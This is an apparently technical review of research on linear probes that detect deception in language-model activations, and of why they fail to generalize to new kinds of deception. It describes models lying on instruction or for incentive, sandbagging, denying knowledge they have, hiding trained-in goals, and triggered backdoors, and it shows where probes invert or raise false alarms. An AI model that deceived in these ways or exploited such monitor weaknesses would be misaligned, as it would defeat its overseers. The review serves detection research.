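# Representation geometry and whether deception probes generalize to unseen kinds of deception

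## What a deception probe is and what generalization asks of it

A deception probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how likely the model is to be deceiving. Researchers want probes because a model's output can look benign when its internal reasoning does not, a worry behind Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Probes also take little extra compute, since they reuse activations the model computes anyway. But people can only train a probe on kinds of deception they already have examples of, and they mostly want it to detect kinds they have not yet seen.

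### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open Meta model used in much of this research, each activation has 8,192 entries. A 200-token reply yields 200 activations at each layer, and most researchers average them into a single vector for the whole reply. The word "activation" covers both the vector for one token and the average.

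A linear probe scores an activation x by its dot product with one fixed vector w, the probe direction:

score(x) = w · x

That is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, the score measures how far x lies along w, and a high score means "probably deceptive".

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of an image-recognition network without changing the network. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that simple true and false statements separate linearly in the activations of LLaMA-2 models. It is less clear why a model forms such a "truth direction", but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) built a one-layer toy model in which one arises because true statements tend to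 appear near other true statements.

### What the labels mean

To train a probe, researchers need replies with the label "honest" or "deceptive", and these labels are harder to get than they sound.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the dictionary definition, a false statement made with the intention to deceive, is both too narrow and too broad. Philosophers do agree, as Viebahn explains in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, that a liar asserts something they disbelieve. Work on language models mostly builds on that idea. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute count a reply as a lie when the model makes a false statement while believing it to be false.

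A lie differs from an honest mistake in that the speaker believes the statement is false. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it gives that answer in every setting, it is wrong but not lying. If it answers "Canberra" whenever it is not under pressure, and "Sydney" only when its instructions give it a reason to mislead, it has lied. The false sentence is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the model lied.

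Researchers therefore test what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), they ask the model a neutral question three times, add two questions about related details, and don't count a lie if the answers are inconsistent. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) questioned the model neutrally and then under pressure, and had a second model review the apparent contradictions. The review changed about a quarter of the labels, which is a lot of noise for a detector to learn from.

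A deception probe may fail on a dataset because the examples labeled deceptive are not deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors, hallucinations, and statements that a model knows are false but makes without intending to deceive. They point out that a model playing a deceptive character may only be following the fiction, and that a prompt may lead the model to believe the "lie" it tells. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

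Deception is broader than lying. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, known as sandbagging, deceives its examiners even if it writes nothing plainly false. Most datasets used for deception probes include both lies and deception without lying.

### From labelled replies to a direction

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe in a typical way. They took replies to role-play scenarios that a language model had graded as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and discarded the ambiguous ones. They ran the rest through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged the layer 15 activations over each reply, and fitted a probe to the averages. Cooney and colleagues instead trained one of their probes on matched pairs. They placed factual statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive, so that each pair differed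 in instruction but not in topic.

The simplest way to get a direction from such data is the difference of means. Let d be the average activation of the deceptive replies and h the average of the honest ones. Then

w = d − h

and the probe direction runs straight from the centre of one class to the centre of the other.

Logistic regression is the more common choice. It turns the score into a probability,

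p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and a computer searches for the w and the constant b that make the labels most probable. Each deceptive example costs −log p(x), each honest one costs −log(1 − p(x)), and the search minimizes the total, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark explain why, and an invented example illustrates the reason. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Deception moves it by +1 along the first axis, and honesty moves it by −1. Replies also vary in formality, independently of the label. Formal replies shift by +2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and informal ones by −2. Formality averages out within each class, so the difference of means points along the first axis, with unit direction (1, 0). But a formal honest reply then scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, higher than an informal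 deceptive reply, which scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Logistic regression without a penalty gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the formality direction, so every deceptive reply scores 0.8 and every honest one scores −0.8.

The tilt is a clear improvement on this data, but it causes errors on new replies in which formality is constant and some other feature, say length, shifts activations by 2 up or down the second axis. The difference of means is unaffected by length and ranks every reply correctly. Along the tilted direction, length shifts scores by 1.2 in either direction, so some honest replies (−0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4) score above some deceptive ones (0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4). These errors occur because logistic regression fitted the tilt to the nuisance variation in its training set.

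Between the two sits linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means explicitly:

w = Σ⁻¹(d − h)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means. It measures the within-class spread, which is how far and in which directions the examples of each class scatter around their mean. This spread helps determine the direction found by discriminant analysis and logistic regression, but does not affect the difference of means.

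No method has clearly performed best in experiments. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression on new datasets and had more causal influence on the model's output. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared all three methods and chose logistic regression because it generalized best between their types of true and false statements.

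### AUROC, thresholds and false alarms

A probe gives each example a score, and AUROC measures how well those scores rank deceptive examples above honest ones. It is the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank honest replies above deceptive ones, which is called an inversion. Hopkins and colleagues preferred AUROC to accuracy because accuracy also depends on the cutoff, and a bad cutoff can give a probe low accuracy even when it ranks examples well.

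Anyone who runs a monitor still needs a threshold, which is usually chosen by fixing the false-alarm rate first. For example, if exactly ten of 1,000 replies to ordinary requests exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 1%. If 150 of 200 deceptive replies also exceed it, the probe detects 75% of deceptive replies at that rate. When deception is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Among 100,000 replies of which 100 are deceptive, this probe would raise 75 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

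A probe can do well on one grade and fail the other. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on replies in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A probe at the model's middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. This is possible because AUROC compares the lies only with honest answers from the same dataset, while the threshold comes from ordinary requests.

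Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method, they found that the released code set the threshold using single-token scores, although the probe judges a reply by its average score over tokens. With the threshold set on whole replies, detection on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%. This kind of error doesn't affect AUROC, which is a good reason to use AUROC for questions about geometry, but a high AUROC doesn't show that a probe would make a usable monitor.

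### Frozen and refitted probes

A kind of deception is a family of cases that share a motive, a setting and an object of the lie, such as flattering a user or hiding knowledge. Researchers say a probe "transfers" or "generalizes" when it works beyond its training data, but both words cover two different questions. Suppose somebody trains a probe on kind A and then encounters kind B.

One question is whether a frozen probe, which keeps the same w, works on B. The other is whether the model's activations contain what a refitted probe, meaning a new one fitted to labelled examples of B, would need to work. The model and its activations are the same in both cases, and only the vector changes.

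Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play, froze it, and tested it on sandbagging, where it scored an AUROC of 0.606, not far above chance. A second probe, fitted to sandbagging data and tested on held-out examples, scored 0.869, even though it was confined to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most. Those directions therefore contained information that could identify sandbagging, but training on role-play had picked a direction that made poor use of it. The experiment covers one small model and one training set, so it shows that such a gap can occur but says little about how large the gap usually is.

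If a frozen linear probe ranks B well, a probe refitted on B should too, at least with enough data, because refitting can find the same vector. Good refitted performance is therefore necessary for a good frozen probe, but far from sufficient.

Inversions show the difference most clearly. On the same denials of knowledge, another probe, which used activations from layer 20 of Llama, had an AUROC of 0.12. Reversing its sign raises that to 0.88, so the activations clearly separate the classes. But nobody would know to reverse it without some labelled lies of that kind, and anyone who has those can refit the probe.

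One vector can sometimes detect two kinds of deception even when a probe trained on only one kind fails on the other. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual statements performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all their data together did well on every part of it, so there was a shared direction that training on one kind alone did not find.

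Until a developer has caught examples of a new kind of deception, a monitor can only use the frozen probe, so the frozen probe's score is the one that matters. Once the developer has caught a few examples, they can label them and refit the probe, and the refitted score becomes the relevant one.

A model's activations on honest replies form one cloud and its activations on deceptive replies form another, and these clouds may be loose or tight. Classifiers trained for a long time often shrink each class almost to a point, a pattern known as neural collapse. Tight, well-separated clouds make it easy for a probe to classify replies in the training data. But the frozen probe has to score two other clouds, those of the new kind of deception and its honest counterpart, along a line chosen without seeing them. It is an open question whether tighter honest and deceptive clouds would help the probe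 do that, make no difference, or make it worse.

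## What counts as a new kind of deception, and how far probes reach

Every reply a monitor scores is new in some respect. A probe may still work on a new topic but fail badly when the model has a new reason for lying, so claims that probes do or don't generalize are hard to compare without knowing what changed between the training data and the test data.

### Five ways a case can be new

Suppose a probe's training data consist of short factual statements that a model reads after an instruction to be honest or to lie. A test case can differ from them in at least five ways:

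| What is new | Training data | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Lies about animals | Lies about cities |
| Wording | Lies in English | The same lies in Russian |
| Motive | Lies on instruction | Lies to hide an illegal trade |
| Object of the lie | Lies about the world | Lies about what the model itself knows |
| Author of the text | Statements that researchers supplied | Replies that the model wrote |

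Deception counts as a new kind if its motive or object is new, but not if only the topic or wording changes. Who wrote the lie is a property of the dataset rather than of the lie itself. If researchers paste a sentence into the model's reply, the model processes the sentence without having generated it, so its activations may lack whatever accompanies a decision to deceive.

The evidence suggests that probes generalize most easily to a new topic, then to new wording, a new motive and a new object, roughly in that order, though most test sets change several of these at once.

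Topic seems to matter least. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the subject matter of the training facts and three other choices. Subject matter accounted for only 2.5% of the variance in the probes' performance on deception datasets.

The evidence on wording is mixed. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest replies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes misclassified negated versions of sentences from their own training data. Adding "not" to a sentence changes far fewer words than translating it, but it reverses the meaning. "Wording" is therefore a loose category, and how much a change in wording harms a probe's accuracy depends on which features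 of wording the probe relies on.

When the motive for lying changes, a probe can lose some accuracy in one direction and almost none in the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that contained a fact and either an instruction to deceive about it or only an incentive to do so. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies achieved an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The weaker direction matters more in practice, because researchers can produce instructed lies in bulk but mostly want to catch spontaneous ones.

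Probe scores appear to fall more when the model lies about a new kind of thing. Cooney and colleagues prompted a Qwen model to hide that it knew the user's gender. A probe built using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method scored 0.68 on these denials, against 0.91 on lies about trivia. A prompt made the model lie in both cases, so fine-tuning can't explain the drop. But the denials are also worded quite differently from wrong trivia answers, which may explain some of it.

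### Role-play, sandbagging and "I do not know"

Some of the most common test cases are hard to place in this scheme.

In a typical role-play scenario, the model plays an employee who has exaggerated their part in a project, and a manager asks for details. The motive belongs to the character and the lie concerns an invented world, so the model may only be following the fiction. Smith and colleagues also point out that calling a behaviour strategic deception requires some idea of what the model would do in other situations. A stick insect, for example, misleads its predators without having a strategy. If a probe trained on role-play misses a realistic lie, the lie may be a new kind of deception, or the probe may never have detected deception at all. Natarajan and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

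"Sandbagging" describes a behaviour that models can show for very different reasons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a system prompt that instructed Llama to answer questions about dangerous science wrongly and gave it a step-by-step procedure for doing so. Because the model is following an instruction, this sandbagging closely resembles ordinary instructed lying. Other researchers fine-tune a model until it does badly on certain tests, and Cooney and colleagues cite one team's remark that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." What the deception is about is also ambiguous. A wrong answer about a virus is a false statement about the world, but it misleads the examiner about the model's ability.

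A false "I do not know" is the sharpest case. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a denial as a lie if the model showed a belief about the answer under neutral questioning, and as honest otherwise. In one such dataset, Al Zami and colleagues found 78 lies and 112 honest replies that consist of exactly the same sentence. When a model denies knowledge it has about a weapons question, the denial is false even if one could read it as a polite refusal.

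### How far a probe for instructed lying reaches

The most encouraging results come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose main training set contains no deception. For each example, they told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted a true statement as its reply, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They discarded the last five tokens of the reply, so that it could still have ended in a falsehood, and fitted a logistic regression to activations from layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Since the reply is the same under both instructions, the hope is that the activations differ mainly in the model's intention.

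They then froze the probe and tested it on replies that Llama wrote itself. In the insider-trading scenario, Llama works as a trading assistant, makes an illegal trade on a tip about a merger, and reports to its manager. In a follow-up, the manager asks whether it knew about the merger. The probe's AUROC was 0.999 on the reports, 0.974 on the follow-ups, 0.964 on role-play and 0.983 on sandbagging. All four sets differ from the training data in topic, wording and authorship. Role-play and insider trading also involve a new motive, and in insider trading the model lies about its own conduct.

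The scores somewhat overstate the probe's performance. The follow-up set has only 24 honest replies against 630 deceptive ones, and restoring the ambiguous role-play replies, which the researchers had excluded, lowers the AUROC on that set from 0.964 to 0.913. Even so, the probe clearly works on data it wasn't trained on.

The detection rate of 95 to 99% at a 1% false-alarm rate is weaker evidence than it looks, even apart from the error in the threshold. The probe also gave high scores, often above the threshold, to honest replies in scenarios that involve deception. In a second role-play dataset, the scenarios came in pairs, and only one in each pair gave the model a reason to lie. Honest replies scored higher when that reason was present. So the probe responds partly to the subject of deception, or to the temptation to deceive. This raises the measured detection rate, because every deceptive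 reply comes from such a scenario and the ordinary replies used to set the threshold do not.

In use, the same tendency would cause false alarms in the situations where a developer most needs to tell honest behaviour from dishonest. In one role-play reply, an employee admitted to having "misspoken" about their role in a project. The reply is honest, yet it scored at the 100th percentile of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged current probes insufficient as a robust defence.

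They also trained a probe on role-play. It separated held-out role-play replies perfectly and did slightly better than the main probe on insider-trading reports, but significantly worse on sandbagging. Their explanation is that the main training set and the sandbagging set both involve an instruction to lie. This fits the scheme well, because the motive stays the same from instructed pairs to instructed sandbagging but changes from role-play to sandbagging.

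The strong results also depend on the model and the layer. Natarajan and colleagues used the same instruction to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B, and the probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging, which is close to chance. In Llama, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that moving the probe two layers deeper cut its detection rate on insider trading to nearly zero, although the probe still ranked the replies reasonably well.

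An informal test from August 2026 suggests the same for small models. It ran the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging replies through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes had average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out replies from the dataset they were trained on, but averaged 0.468 across 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging gave inverted scores in all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273.

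This is weak evidence because the small models processed text that the 70-billion-parameter Llama had written, and the role-play set consists of free dialogue while the sandbagging set is multiple-choice answers. Yoo and Skapars, using a deeper layer, got 0.606 for transfer from role-play to sandbagging on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models in the informal test. The informal test's result for that model was 0.157. A gap that large on one model suggests that no single number can describe how well probes transfer from role-play to sandbagging.

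### Lies about the model's own knowledge

Kretschmar and colleagues built the benchmark Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover a wider range of lies. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it has seven datasets containing 72,863 honest and lying replies, all written by four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families.

The datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. In one, a prompt tells the model to lie. In another, the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. A third uses the insider-trading scenario. Two more put hazardous questions in a harmful context, where the model may pick an answer it believes is wrong or deny knowing the answer. The last two come from fine-tuned models, one that knows the user's gender and denies it, and one that answers questions wrongly whenever a trigger phrase appears.

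The labels vary in quality. Cooney and colleagues used a second model to check Llama's multiple-choice answers to the hazardous questions. The second model disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels, partly because the underlying question set has many wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Nobody knows how much this affects the probes' scores, but even a perfect lie detector would not get a perfect score on this dataset.

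On most of the seven datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. The benchmark's standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.682 on the five sets that the ordinary Llama wrote. Probes trained on one of the benchmark's own datasets also generalized poorly. Al Zami and colleagues trained separate Llama probes on each of the five sets and on the instruction pairs. The average AUROC was 0.983 on a probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and six of the 30 cross-dataset combinations were inversions.

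The standard probe's worst result, an AUROC of 0.12 on denials of knowledge, may mostly reflect the wording of the replies rather than show that the model represents this kind of lie as the opposite of an ordinary lie. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial, without using any activations, gets an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that responded only to whether a reply was a denial, and scored denials as *less* deceptive than other replies, would therefore get about 0.08, which is close to the observed 0.12.

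Neither very high nor very low scores on this dataset are good evidence about deception, because random directions can produce both. Al Zami and colleagues scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions at Llama's middle layer, and the middle 95% of AUROCs reached up to 0.926. Reversing a direction with that score would give 0.074. The standard recipe's probe scored 0.936 at the same layer, barely above the top of that range. On the replies that consist of the identical sentence, the probe drops to 0.779, while random directions reach 0.733. The probe therefore detects a little besides wording, but this could be a difference between the questions, since the lies and the honest denials answer different ones.

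The insider-trading results are another reason to be careful about the choice of layer. At Llama's middle layer, the probe trained on instruction pairs inverts on the benchmark's insider-trading set, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got near-perfect results on their own insider-trading data at layer 22. They also found that performance on the manager's follow-up question fell sharply past layer 29.

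### More flexible probes and other forms of lying

If the problem is that a straight line can't separate honest from deceptive activations, a more flexible probe should help. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using activations from layers about 20% and 66% of the way through the model. One of its more flexible probes adds quadratic terms, so it can respond to pairs of features as well as individual ones. The paper compared these probes with a probe trained on labelled examples from each test set. The table gives AUROCs for both layers.

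| Test set | Logistic regression | Quadratic probe | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The quadratic probe was usually no better than logistic regression, and on denials of knowledge it inverted just as badly. One exception was on Gemma 2 27B, where the quadratic probe scored 0.54 on denials of knowledge, close to chance, while logistic regression scored 0.35. A more flexible probe can fit the training data in more ways, but none of these has to carry over to new data. A probe restricted to two dimensions, one for truth and one for whether a sentence is negated, matched logistic regression on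 average.

Unlike the other probes, those in the last column used activations from after the original reply. The researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, and took the activations at the end of that answer. The results show that a probe can separate the classes using activations taken after such a question, but not how well a refitted probe would do on the original reply.

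Moustafa and colleagues also varied the form of the lies in the training data. A lie can be a fabrication, an omission or an exaggeration, whatever its motive or object. They added 1,000 examples from a larger collection to the usual training data, using one form at a time or a mixture. No form was best overall. At the shallow layer, adding exaggerations worked best for false claims about the model itself, and adding omissions worked best for denials of knowledge. At the deep layer, omissions worked best on both sets of hazardous questions. For hiding the user's gender, the usual training data alone worked best at both layers.

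The mixture was never the best choice. This is only weak evidence against training on varied lies, because the researchers used one model and a small sample, and did not run significance tests.

### One probe for everything, or one for each kind

It may be better to give up on a general detector and train a probe for each threat. Natarajan and colleagues make the best case for this. Their 2,000 probes varied in training facts, layer, choice of tokens and the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or dishonest. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers of Gemma, but the gap between 70.6% and 2.5% is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

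One study used instruction pairs written for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, white lies and dishonesty under pressure. Across ten test datasets, the probe based on the default instruction had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small amount of held-out data from three of the datasets, raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797.

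The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test labels to pick the probe. Picking the best of 16 noisy scores will show some improvement even if the probes are equally good. To check for this, the researchers picked the best probe on half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. However, this check still uses labels from the same dataset.

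A harder test is whether a developer who knows only the name of the threat could pick the right probe. On newly generated datasets, one for each of the 16 types, the probe with the matching name was among the best three for eight types and beat the default for twelve. That is better than guessing, but for the other eight types, at least three probes with different names did better than the matching one.

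The gains were also uneven. On a set of lies told under social pressure, the probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from the default probe's 0.374 to 0.697. For sandbagging, a concealment probe raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. Where the default already scored 0.984, matching added nothing. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.697 is not very useful, and probes that the researchers trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Even a well-chosen frozen probe closes only about a third of the gap between the default probe and probes trained on labelled examples from the test dataset.

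### Is deception several things, or did training find the wrong direction?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that developers should stop looking for a universal detector. Their results are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it.

A probe trained on one kind of deception may fail on another because the model represents the two kinds along unrelated directions. It may also fail because the two kinds share a direction that training on one of them missed, as Ying and colleagues found for factual statements and sycophantic lies. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, many directions separate the training data, and the data gives no reason to prefer the one that works for both kinds.

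Both of these explanations predict high scores for refitted probes, so the scores can't show which is right. The scores may also be partly due to surface cues, meaning features of wording, format or topic that correlate with the label in one dataset. In the informal test on small models, probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 even on a model with 1 billion parameters. It seems more likely that the two classes of answers differ in some simple way than that so small a model represents sandbagging exceptionally clearly.

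Natarajan and colleagues also compared how their probes scored the same replies, and found that the probes for the 16 types fell into four groups. They read this as a sign of several directions for deceptive intent. But different instructions would produce somewhat different probes even if the model had only one such direction, because every instruction has its own associations. The groups are therefore only indirect evidence about the model.

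A better test is to train a probe on several kinds of deception together and see whether this helps it detect a kind left out. If the kinds had nothing in common, this shouldn't help. Al Zami and colleagues ran a version of this test on Llama. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. When they trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, the average rose to 0.850, or 0.915 excluding the denials of knowledge.

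Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Telling FIBS*, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In almost all of them, the conversation or common knowledge shows that the model's statement is false. They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could detect from the text. Some of these came from models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of eight such models, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. In one comparison, two models denied the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one was lying, and the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

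This is the strongest evidence against the view that a probe trained on other lies can't detect lies the model tells about itself. It doesn't show that one linear direction is enough, because the probe is a small neural network that takes in many layers and tokens at once. Before scoring the model, the researchers also asked it whether it had been truthful. The model's own tendency to answer "yes" or "no" did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

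The probe clearly failed in one case, scoring 0.63 on a model fine-tuned to do badly at maths. The score rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the model doing badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this to mean that the model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal until it saw the evidence. If they are right, there was no lie for the probe to detect without that example, and the labels were wrong.

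On balance, these results favour the view that narrow training finds the wrong direction, at least for lies in which the model states something it believes to be false. The apparent variety shrinks considerably with broader training data or better labels. The main remaining doubt concerns denials of knowledge, where wording and lying are too closely tied in the existing data to settle the question.

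Whether different kinds of deception share a direction affects whether changing the geometry of a model's activations can improve probes. If two kinds lie along unrelated directions, clustering the examples of one kind more tightly does not help a frozen probe detect the other. If they share a direction, tighter clusters could make that direction easier to find, or could make some other direction fit the training data even better.

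## How tightly classes cluster, and how to measure it

A cluster can be tight in every direction or only along the direction a probe uses, and the common measures of tightness often give conflicting results. Most interest in tight clusters comes from image classification, where they appear as a side effect of long training.

### Neural collapse in image classifiers

An image classifier turns each picture into a final activation, and its last layer scores that activation with one weight vector per class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 such networks on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of examples in each class. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The final activations settled into a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse.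 It has four parts:

1. Within-class spread shrinks towards zero, so all the training pictures of cats get nearly the same activation.
2. The class means become evenly spaced. Measured from the overall average, they have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as wide as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(C − 1).
3. The weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
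4. The network assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean.

A deception probe has only two classes, so the class means are always evenly spaced. Measured from their midpoint, they have equal lengths and point in opposite directions. Even with more classes, the average angle between means is weak evidence of collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proved that if the centred means of C classes have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is −1/(C − 1) whatever the network has learned.

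The shrinking spread is therefore the part that matters for honest and deceptive replies. If each class shrank to a point, the difference of means and unpenalized logistic regression would give the same direction, because there would be no variation within the classes, such as formality in the earlier example, to change the probe's direction.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that even an image classifier can collapse on its training images without collapsing on test images from the same classes. Collapse also takes a long time to develop. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class spread through training runs of ordinary length, including runs of BERT, an older language model, on two text-classification datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse in any of them.

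### CDNV and its directional version

The most common measure of tightness is class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV, which Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced partly because it makes error bounds easier to prove. Let d and h again be the mean activations of the deceptive and honest replies. Let v_d be the average squared distance of deceptive activations from d, and v_h the same for honest activations and h. Then

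CDNV = (v_d + v_h) / (2‖d − h‖²)

where ‖d − h‖ is the distance between the two means. A value of 0 means full collapse. Multiplying every activation by the same number leaves CDNV unchanged, so it is comparable between layers with larger and smaller activations. Some papers leave out the 2, which doubles every value.

CDNV adds up the spread in all directions, although a linear probe reads only one. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, therefore defined a directional version. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from h to d. For each class,

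directional CDNV = (variance of u · x within the class) / ‖d − h‖²

and averaging the two classes gives a single number. It can't exceed CDNV, and in high dimensions it can be far smaller. If the clouds are equally wide in every direction, it equals CDNV divided by the number of entries in an activation. In Llama's 8,192 dimensions, round clouds with a CDNV of 8 would have a directional CDNV of about 0.001. The standard deviation along the line between the means would then be only 3% of the distance between them.

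A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose the deceptive replies centre on (1, 0) and the honest ones on (−1, 0). Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second, which might track the length of the reply, has a standard deviation of 6. The within-class spread is 0.2² + 6² = 36.04, and the squared distance between the means is 4. So

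CDNV = (36.04 + 36.04) / (2 × 4) = 9.01

directional CDNV = 0.2² / 4 = 0.01

A probe along the first axis would make almost no mistakes, because it scores deceptive replies near 1 and honest replies near −1, and a cutoff at 0 lies five standard deviations from either mean. Yet the classes look thoroughly mixed when measured by CDNV.

Swapping the two standard deviations makes the clouds wide along the line between the means and narrow across it. CDNV is still 9.01, but directional CDNV rises to 9. If the clouds are bell-shaped, the same probe's AUROC falls to 0.59.

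Real activations often resemble the first case. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) found that directional CDNV fell sharply during the training of image models without labels, even where CDNV stayed large.

The original measure of neural collapse is closer to directional CDNV than to standard CDNV. Papyan and colleagues used Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks a pseudoinverse, and C is the number of classes. For two classes of equal size, this is exactly twice the directional CDNV.

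### The Fisher ratio and effective rank

Directional CDNV looks only along the line between the means, but a probe trained by logistic regression can use a different direction. The Fisher separation ratio allows for this. For any direction w, it compares the squared gap between the classes with the spread within them:

J(w) = (w · (d − h))² / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is again the within-class covariance matrix. Along the line between the means, J is one divided by the directional CDNV. The direction with the highest J is the one that linear discriminant analysis finds.

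In the formality example, the directional CDNV is 0.36 and the difference of means has an AUROC of only 0.75, but the best Fisher ratio is infinite because the tilted direction has no within-class spread.

The direction that maximizes this ratio is easy to overfit. With far more dimensions than training examples, there is almost always a direction along which the training examples of each class have no spread, so the best ratio is infinite whether or not the model represents deception. The ratio is informative only if the direction is fitted with a penalty or the ratio is measured on held-out examples.

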